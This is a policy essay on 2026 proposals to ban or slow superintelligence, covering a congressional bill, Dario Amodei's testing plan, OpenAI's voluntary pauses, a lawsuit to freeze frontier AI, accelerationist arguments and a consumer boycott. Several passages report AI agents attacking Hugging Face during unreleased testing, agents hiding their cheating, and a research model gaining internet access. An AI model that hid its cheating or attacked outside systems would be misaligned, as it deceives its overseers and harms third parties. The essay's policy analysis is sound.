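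The exception might be research on dangerous behaviour. Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, change their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which is milder than a ban. If Casar's description is right and the ban applies to systems of any size, it could stop safety researchers from training small models to deceive in order to study how to detect deception. The sponsors could easily avoid this by exempting supervised experiments.

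### Whether today's models would be illegal

The sponsors' September summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Reports on the bill, which was introduced three weeks later, describe a stricter definition. Roll Call says the AI must be one that "exceeds" human cognition, and Stan says it must beat people in "most" domains or tasks. Either the sponsors narrowed the definition or the reporters paraphrased it loosely. The difference matters a lot, because a model can match people at a broad range of tasks and still not beat them at most.

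A prosecutor trying to show that the leading models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, already fit the summary's definition could most easily start with mathematics. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is infeasible in general. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes a specialist who had worked on the problem for years and said the proof uses a completely new construction. The same month OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Hardly any human could have produced either proof. The company may have used models it doesn't sell, but that would be no defence, since the bill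 covers development as well as deployment.

A defence lawyer could cite in reply *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), in which Kelly and other Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and slightly changed questions, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Small lapses like these can ruin long jobs. If any mistake ruined a fifty-step job, a worker who got each step right 97% of the time would complete it only about 22% of the time (0.97<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.22).

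I expect the prosecutor would have the stronger argument under the summary's wording. A "broad range" of tasks need not include every task, and a system that sees badly could still match people in law, programming, mathematics and writing. The exam also makes models look worse than they usually are, because the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. Models can often catch their own mistakes by checking their work.

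| Possible test | Would the leading models of December 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Match an ordinary adult across a broad range of tasks | Almost certainly |
| Match experts across a broad range of tasks | Probably, though their lapses give a defendant something to argue |
| Exceed people in most domains or tasks | Unclear, since it depends on which tasks count and who the people are |
| Be able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment | Probably not, given METR's view that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe |

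So if Congress passed the summary's definition as it stands, some existing products would probably become illegal. The Constitution bars Congress from punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them, so OpenAI's engineers could not go to prison for having trained Astra. But the company might have to stop offering it.

The sponsors probably don't intend this. Their bill sets up charters for advanced AI, which would have little purpose if most advanced models were already forbidden as superintelligence. A court might therefore read the definition narrowly. It might also refuse to enforce the criminal penalties, because American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what is forbidden. With 20 years in prison at stake, it would be better if Congress itself specified the tasks, the human comparison and the required reliability.

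The ban on precursor characteristics could cover existing models even under the stricter definition. OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their cheating in July, and most leading chatbots can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one. A useful law would have to distinguish a model that can deceive people from one that does so against its users' wishes.

### Amodei's slowdown

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to slow AI development rather than ban superintelligence. His proposals became more demanding during 2026. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes him as saying in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had set a similar condition in January.

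In June Amodei called for compulsory testing of AI models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists four dangers he wanted the tests to cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Qualified outsiders would run the tests, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that he based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before airlines can use them.

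In September, after the summer's cyberattacks, Anthropic's CEO published a three-step plan to curb AI development, telling readers that "we owe it to humanity to try" (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*). On 30 November he set out five principles for legislation and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

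Amodei thinks good choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small, though never zero. He also argues that AI systems can be the best defence against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. If so, a ban would deprive careful developers of the tools they need to protect everyone else. Yudkowsky would answer that nobody knows how to build those tools safely once they become powerful enough.

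Supporters of a ban consider the plan too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), AI safety experts warn that it would still allow dangerous progress, and Casar says, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Sanders compares AI development to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. The comparison is fair if development leads to disaster at any speed. If superintelligence were three years away, a law that halved the pace would add three years, which would help only if researchers used them to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.

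The July attack also exposes a weakness in Amodei's June proposal. OpenAI's experimental models were still unreleased when they attacked Hugging Face, so an inspection before release would have come too late. His later plan to slow development addresses that problem better. Sanders and Casar's pause might have stopped such an experiment, but after the pause they would license advanced AI much as Amodei wanted to in June, with government approval before release. They disagree with Amodei most about superintelligence, which they would never license.

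Companies also have a legal reason to want a slowdown written into law. In September AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, claiming that their public support for a plan to "pace the frontier" was an illegal agreement between competitors (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. A statute that required them all to slow down would remove most of the antitrust risk, because they would be slowing down to comply with the law and wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

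### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has shown that a company can stop on its own. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

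These were real halts, and they led to specific safety changes. But together they lasted less than four weeks, while the 2023 letter called for at least six months. OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume, and its rivals had no obligation to stop. The company was also under legal pressure from Florida, which had sued it in June and asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight.

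### The lawsuit of 12 November

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses, asking the San Francisco Superior Court to halt frontier AI development. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

Their case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

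- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The hacking claim is the easiest to connect to existing law because breaking into computers is already a crime, though the plaintiffs would still have to show that a company is responsible for what its agents did. No statute forbids developing AGI, so to challenge that the plaintiffs need to argue more broadly that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or property. Courts have more often applied the idea to pollution and dangerous products than to things companies have yet to build.

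Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own executives. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Sam Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites a document filed that week for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which the company warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they don't show that any particular practice is illegal. If they help win the case, other executives may keep their worries to themselves.

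The plaintiffs must also show that they have a right to sue. Since 2004, private parties using this law have had to prove that they lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This argument might succeed, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Still, the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* indicates that lawyers quoted in September doubted anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

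### What the court could order

The plaintiffs want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would stop each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day the plaintiffs sued. The second would stop the companies from letting AI independently conduct or direct research on more capable systems. People could keep using today's chatbots, and human researchers could still study AI as long as they didn't build a stronger system.

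A company couldn't get around a limit on capability by training more efficiently, as it could with the Sanders-Casar bill. But someone would have to measure capability, and outsiders may not have tested some companies' strongest systems. The order might also discourage useful repairs. If Google fixed the visual mistakes its researchers found, its model would be more reliable and therefore, in an ordinary sense, more capable, and a judge would have to decide whether Google could release it.

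The order would bind only the companies that the nonprofits sued, so Chinese developers and other American ones could continue. The bill's pause would apply to every developer in the United States.

California has also sued OpenAI under the same law, but it gives a different account of the July attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, with safeguards removed, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. If the state is right, a judge could order better containment and monitoring without freezing development. The nonprofits have to persuade the court that such measures would be inadequate because the companies cannot reliably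 control their systems. The state's case is easier because it concerns a completed attack with an identifiable victim.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no formal response from any defendant as of 13 November. Even if the nonprofits won, the companies would almost certainly appeal, and they could raise the untested argument that the First Amendment protects training.

### Opposition and prospects

Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass under Republican control, although some employees of AI companies support it. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January. Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs, and Sanders will also have to reintroduce the data-centre moratorium. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.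 If this one passed, Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

At the United Nations in September, Trump criticized what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He thinks the United States is winning the AI race and that whoever wins superintelligence wins outright. Casar said some people in the industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would begin first.

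Groups that fear superintelligence disagree about how far to go. When the bill appeared, the Alliance for Secure AI praised its sponsors but declined to endorse it, and asked for "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later the Alliance joined the lawsuit, which would freeze the five companies' progress indefinitely. The order requested in the suit is in some ways stricter than the bill, so the Alliance may see the suit partly as a way to pressure Congress.

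The administration's record is less consistent than Trump's speeches. An executive order in June asked companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their best models. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as licensing in practice. On 29 September OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that asks companies to commission outside safety checks but sets no deadline or penalty. Swenson notes that Trump has said he is open to more guardrails.

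Compulsory testing therefore has a better chance than a ban, since Amodei already supports it and the government has blocked models without a new law. Congress could also choose something much weaker. On the day Sanders announced his bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams describes it as directing a federal standards agency to publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents. The bill would not require any company to stop training models.

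## The case for faster development

Accelerationists want AI development to go faster, so they reject both Sanders's ban and Amodei's slowdown. Their best-known advocate is Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the early web-browser company Netscape and now helps run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so he thinks any slowdown will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

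Someone who votes for a moratorium doesn't intend anyone's death, so "murder" is the wrong word. If delay did count as murder, a company that caused a catastrophe by hurrying would be guilty of something far worse. But delay can lead to deaths, and it is possible to estimate how many.

### Three different reasons to hurry

Some accelerationists think the danger is imaginary. In a June 2023 essay, quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is not a living thing shaped by evolution. As Wladawsky-Berger (2023) explains the argument, a machine is no more likely to decide to kill you than your toaster is. But the extinction argument assumes only that a system can choose actions that bring about some outcome, which it can do without being alive. OpenAI's agents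 did that in the July attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating, though this doesn't show that a superintelligence would kill anyone.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has taught machine learning to millions of people online, also rejects the extinction argument but takes other harms more seriously. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) objects to organisations that survey people to find out which fears will turn them against AI. He cites a large British study in which warnings about extinction mostly failed, while warnings about warfare and the environment worked better. He draws a comparison with nuclear power, where he thinks exaggerated fears led to millions of early deaths from air pollution caused by other energy sources.

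The nuclear comparison is a good argument against stopping AI over ordinary accidents. It is weaker as an answer to the fear of extinction, since no reactor accident could have killed everyone. Ng is right to criticise groups that promote worries they don't share, but a campaign that tests its slogans may still be correct.

Other people accept the danger but think delay would be worse. In *Why I'm not doing PauseAI*, a daily ChatGPT user with a doctorate agrees that a superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, but objects that a pause would sacrifice AI's benefits and that safety researchers need real systems to study. Someone working on alignment in the 1990s, for example, wouldn't have focused on language models.

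The writer also thought the danger was far off because language models couldn't act by themselves, and doubted that any future GPT could install a 3D-graphics program and make a sphere in it. Today's AI agents have made that prediction out of date. The essay also concedes that developers should probably pause if they approach dangerous capabilities without knowing how to make them safe, so its reasoning supports a pause much better today than when it was published.

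A third group thinks superintelligent successors would be good in themselves. This idea is prominent in effective accelerationism (e/acc), which a Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* identifies him as Guillaume Verdon, whose company, Extropic AI, designs computers based on thermodynamics.

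In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, beff sets out the movement's founding argument, which begins with physics. Matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it up, and living things are especially good at this. Intelligence helps them find more energy, and markets help whole civilisations do the same. He concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation grow, and that intelligence will have to move to non-biological forms to spread among the stars.

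Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a process can be natural without being good. A reader of the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients would be useful to the ecosystem. The argument also depends on the successors having experiences that matter. The notes assume that conscious machines would outcompete unconscious ones, but give no evidence for this. If that is wrong, machines that feel nothing might replace us.

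Giulio Prisco, a writer on futurism, gives both of these last reasons in *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (Mindplex, 2025), his reply to the Statement on Superintelligence. He thinks creating our "mind children" is humanity's cosmic duty, though he hopes flesh-and-blood people will stay relevant. Like Amodei, he thinks good AI is the best defence against bad AI. This argument holds only if someone can build a good superintelligence first.

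These reasons can conflict. Andreessen names Beff Jezos first among his movement's "patron saints", but he insists that all machines work for us and that people will always be their masters. If machines replaced humanity, Andreessen would have been badly wrong, while some e/acc followers might consider it progress.

### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million people die each year out of some 8 billion. Suppose superintelligence would prevent a share *f* of those deaths. Counting every life equally, and only people alive now, a year's delay saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than

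Δp = f × 60 million / 8 billion

If superintelligence would prevent every death, *f* is 1 and the break-even point is 0.75 percentage points. Waiting a year for safety research would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 10% to 9%, but not if it cut the risk only to 9.5%.

Safety research will probably have diminishing returns, because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year, it drops by 2 percentage points in the first year, about 1.3 in the fifth and about 0.7 in the eleventh.

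| Share of deaths that superintelligence would prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Break-even cut in risk | How long waiting is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 million | 0.75 points | 10 years |
| Half | 30 million | 0.375 points | 16 years |
| A tenth | 6 million | 0.075 points | 32 years |

These figures slightly favour hurrying. At a 20% risk, people who die during the delay would have had only an 80% chance of being saved, so the break-even point is closer to 0.6 than 0.75. The calculation also counts a death at 90 and a death at 9 as equal. That makes sense if superintelligence would restore old people to youth. If it would only give them a few more years, extinction would be much worse by comparison, because it would take decades from most of its victims.

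The result depends most on how fast the risk would fall during a halt, which nobody knows. If a halt didn't improve safety, even a short one would lead to deaths with no benefit. Accelerationists who think the risk is close to zero reach the same conclusion, because they see almost no risk to reduce.

### Bostrom's argument for hurrying, then pausing

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make the risk of extinction from AI a serious academic subject, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). About 170,000 people die every day, so he argues that never building superintelligence isn't safe either.

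He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

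The 97% figure is better evidence of a weakness in using average life expectancy than of how much risk to accept. When lifespans are averaged, a small chance of an enormously long life outweighs a near certainty of early death, but few people would take that bet. Bostrom agrees that most people wouldn't flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and he adjusts for this in later versions of the model.

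He then lets people wait while safety improves. The best delay is

t = (1 / r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

where p<sub>0</sub> is the starting risk, r is the rate at which the risk falls, and m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. For a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the answer is only about eight months.

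That is far less than the ten years in the simpler calculation, mainly because of one assumption. To get a life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. That is more than three times the real death rate, because many people are young and most deaths come late in life. Putting the real rate of 0.75% into his formula changes the answer a great deal:

| Starting risk, falling by a tenth each year | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.75% die each year |
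|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 25 years |

The last column is somewhat too high, particularly for the longer delays, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. At a rate of 0.9%, the 11 years become just under ten. But for decisions about the next decade, the real rate is a better guide than Bostrom's. It also changes when to launch. If the starting risk is 20%, using Bostrom's rate would mean launching when the chance of extinction was still almost 19%, while using the real rate would mean waiting until it was about 6%.

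Bostrom wants developers to move quickly to AGI, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before deploying it fully. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety to improve fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. But a system might cause harm before anyone deploys it, as the July attack showed, so a pause is useful only if the system can't escape.

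He prefers a pause in which the leading company gives up some of its lead, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He worries more about government moratoriums. If each new group of leaders is healthy and expects to live for decades, it may prefer to wait a little longer, which is a serious problem for a prohibition with vague conditions.

The old and the sick have the strongest reasons to hurry, since they may not live through a delay, while a healthy child can wait. But not every older person wants to take the risk. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, finds accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

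### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. If their lives count, with *F* as the number of future people and each as important as someone alive now, the break-even point for a year's delay becomes

Δp = 60 million / (8 billion + F)

Counting only people alive now, a one-year delay is justified if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points, so a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of about sixteen months. Counting 100 billion future people as well lowers the reduction needed for a one-year delay to about 0.06 percentage points. Bostrom (2003) calculated that a reduction of one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because humanity might survive for billions of years and settle other galaxies.

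Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately leaves out future generations. In an online discussion, one critic argued that leaving them out practically determines the conclusion, and that real people care whether humanity survives. Bostrom replied that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without fully endorsing it. That is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it means that a government shouldn't treat the paper's delays as recommendations. Bostrom also writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

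Caring about the future doesn't justify waiting forever, though. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy humanity during the delay, and a safe superintelligence might have prevented it. If those dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, even someone who cared only about humanity's survival would stop waiting once another year of research reduced AI's risk by less than about 0.1 percentage points. This reasoning supports a conditional prohibition much better than a permanent one. To defend Stop AI's permanent ban on these terms, someone would have to show that the risk from superintelligence will always be high.

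### What a ban in 2023 would have prevented

A ban that began in 2023 could have left GPT-4 available, so the loss would have been the improvements that later models made over it. A six-month pause would have delayed those improvements, while Yudkowsky's indefinite halt would have prevented the large training runs behind them.

The clearest loss from a pause would have been in mathematics. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. OpenAI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture and the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory weeks earlier. People who opposed a pause in 2023 because they expected AI to make major discoveries were right.

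Andreessen's main claim, however, was about saving lives, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Deaths prevented by models stronger than GPT-4 are hard to identify. Three years may be too short to see them, since Bostrom points out that new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach patients around the world. A ban in 2023 could therefore have caused deaths in the 2030s even if it had not caused many by now.

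Advocates of a ban can reply that narrow AI could supply many of the medical benefits. AlphaFold's protein predictions, which won two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, didn't require a chatbot. Neither did rentosertib, a drug Insilico Medicine designed with specialised AI to treat a deadly lung disease. The drug was in human trials before the 2023 letter and gave encouraging results in a 2025 trial, though with only 71 patients. Driverless cars, which could prevent some of the crashes Andreessen mentions, also use narrow AI.

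A critic in Fortune (2023) responded to Andreessen's charge of murder by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Polak does call for this, and Stop AI's lowest limit would also slow AI in those fields, but most proposals for a ban would allow narrow medical AI.

Narrow AI probably can't do everything a general system could. AlphaFold's developers had about 170,000 known protein structures to train it on and a clear way to score its answers. Researchers trying to stop ageing have no comparable data or scoring method, and a general system that could read the whole literature and plan experiments might help them much more than a narrow one. General models have already contributed to some mathematical research.

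The more that narrow AI can do, the less there is to gain by hurrying towards superintelligence. If narrow AI could prevent half of the deaths that superintelligence would, the break-even point for a year's delay would fall from 0.75 percentage points to 0.375. Bostrom accepts the general point and thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that a treatment developed without AGI would soon reduce age-related decline by 90%, since most people alive today could then expect to live that long.

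### The race with China

Andreessen considers a Chinese victory in AI the greatest danger. According to Wladawsky-Berger, he argued in the June essay that China sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that model abroad. He concluded that the United States and its allies should pursue AI as fast as they can. In his manifesto he adds that military, economic and cultural strength all depend on technology, so democracies that fall behind will lose to their autocratic rivals.

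In Washington, competition with China is a persuasive argument for faster development. Andreessen told Fortune in 2023 that when someone mentions China there, the conversation turns to helping American companies win. His firm, a16z, later cited DeepSeek R1, a strong Chinese model, as evidence that America's lead was not secure. Prisco similarly opposes a Western ban, which he thinks would give China a monopoly on superintelligence and leave criminals and terrorists free to build their own.

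This is a strong objection to the United States stopping alone, but a much weaker one to a ban that also binds China, if inspectors can detect cheating. The objection also assumes that the winner could control what it built. Andreessen can take that for granted because he thinks AI has no goals of its own, so his case for racing depends on his view of the danger. Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously can want the United States to stay ahead of China in chips, narrow AI and today's models without wanting either country to build a superintelligence.

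### What accelerationists would regulate

Few well-known accelerationists want no rules at all. Beff Jezos comes closest, since he would rather let the market discover how to use a new technology than have officials steer it. Accelerationists usually argue that governments should regulate what people do with AI instead of how companies develop it. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for Andreessen's firm, points out that no single law regulates how companies build computers, but someone who uses one to commit a crime is still liable.

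The firm has since published a plan for federal legislation. It would punish harmful uses, set a national standard for transparency about models, and address catastrophic risks to cybersecurity and national security, according to a16z. The Daily Upside reports that it would also require children under 13 to have a parent's permission to use AI, and would treat fraud committed with AI as ordinary fraud. Ng also wants to limit harmful applications. He supports a White House proposal for federal law to override state laws that restrict AI development, because he fears that a bad law in one state could hold back the whole country.

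Rules about use would deal with many present harms, such as scams and faked pornography. They fit the July attack less well, because it began in OpenAI's own testing and no customer was misusing a product. A court could punish the company afterwards, though a disastrous enough test might leave no courts to do so. Only rules about development could have required safer tests beforehand.

Some accelerationists have come to favor a slower pace because they think it will get AI further, faster, in the long run. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The history of nuclear power, which Ng and Andreessen both cite against regulation, gives this some support. Germany closed its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident, so anyone who wants AI to advance quickly for decades has good reason to avoid an accident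 that would lead governments to shut down AI development.

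## Boycotts of AI products and their effect on development

People who want AI development to slow down can stop paying for it without waiting for a law. The results of QuitGPT, a 2026 campaign that asked people to stop using ChatGPT, are some of the best evidence on whether customers can affect how fast companies develop AI.

### What QuitGPT wanted and whom it counted

The QuitGPT campaign began in early 2026 over politics, not the dangers of AI. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes the organisers as a loose coalition of activists. They objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political committee supporting Donald Trump, and to OpenAI's links with ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Townhall reports that the Department of Homeland Security was using GPT-4 to screen job applicants' résumés.

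QuitGPT promised to stop promoting the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to ending all donations to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political committee. OpenAI could have met that condition without slowing its research.

TechRadar reported about 17,000 pledges in the early days of the QuitGPT campaign. The campaign grew much faster after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon at the end of February, during a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of AI. QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants in March and four million by June.

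These totals include more than cancelled subscriptions. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, the 2.5 million also included people who had only promised to quit ChatGPT or posted online about joining the boycott. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* says the campaign based its June total on website signatures, social media shares and app data, so it may have counted some people more than once. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reports the campaign's more useful claim that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions by March. If true, that was about 3% of ChatGPT's paying customers.

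### Where the customers went

*How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, a March analysis by Alberto, gives more independent figures. After the Pentagon deal, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% and downloads fell 13%. The rise in uninstalls started from a low base, since few people uninstall a popular app on an ordinary day. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users, so losing 10 million would have reduced that number by only about 1%.

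Many of those who left went to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Its app, which ranked 131st in Apple's American store at the end of January, rose to first, and Alberto reports that its paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. Switching was easy, and one in five chatbot users already had more than one such app installed, up from one in twenty at the end of 2023.

ChatGPT's share of the American mobile market had been falling long before the boycott. It dropped from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and xAI's Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%.

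Cancellations appear to account for only a small part of the revenue changes that followed the boycott. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew only 18%, to $6.7 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, just after the boycott's peak, and that Anthropic overtook it for the first time. Even if all 1.5 million people who reportedly cancelled had been paying $20 a month and had moved to Claude, they would have taken $90 million a quarter with them, or about 1.3% of OpenAI's revenue. That is also about 1.3% of the $6.8 billion by which Anthropic's revenue grew that quarter.

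Business customers are a much better explanation for Anthropic's growth. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year.

OpenAI then recovered, with revenue rising almost 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter. Dina attributes the rise to new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters.

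Leaving ChatGPT for a close rival may not slow AI down. A company that loses customers this way has a reason to release better models sooner and charge less for them, which encourages more use. The rival also spends its new income on development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarises Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to help improve AI. QuitGPT's effect on competition was probably tiny, but it was as likely to speed development up as to slow it down.

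### What a $20 subscription pays for

Subscriptions are the most direct way to give an AI company money, though customers pay for only part of OpenAI's research. The company spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Research and development cost $19.2 billion, or 56% of all spending, according to the audited accounts (杨, 2026, *OpenAI财务数据*, "OpenAI's financial data"). That was more than customers paid for everything, and investors made up the difference.

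The boycott's organisers saw OpenAI's losses as a weakness. QuitGPT wrote that OpenAI was "losing 3x more than they earn" and that people could make it fail. According to the accounts, the operating loss was 1.6 times revenue. The net loss was nearly three times revenue, but much of it came from accounting charges related to OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company.

If someone cancels a monthly plan, the amount that research loses over a year is

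12 × (p − c) × s

where p is the monthly price, c is what the company spends each month on serving that customer, and s is the share of the lost income that it takes out of research. Suppose the plan costs $20, serving the customer costs $5, and research bears 56% of the loss, in line with its share of spending. Research then loses about $100 a year. The most it could lose is $240, if the customer cost nothing to serve and the company cut nothing else.

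OpenAI's revenue and adjusted operating loss imply that it spent about $20.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If research still takes 56% of spending, it now costs around $47 billion a year. The table uses that estimate, OpenAI's current revenue of about $50 billion a year, and the highest possible loss to research. The second row is Alberto's deliberately drastic scenario, in which 10 million users leave, 5% of whom had been paying.

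| People who cancel a $20 plan for a year | Revenue lost | Share of OpenAI's revenue | Research the money could have paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $240 | 1 part in 200 million | 0.16 seconds |
| 500,000 | $120 million | 0.24% | 22 hours |
| 1.5 million (QuitGPT's claim) | $360 million | 0.7% | 2.8 days |
| 35 million (all individual subscribers in March) | $8.4 billion | 17% | 65 days |

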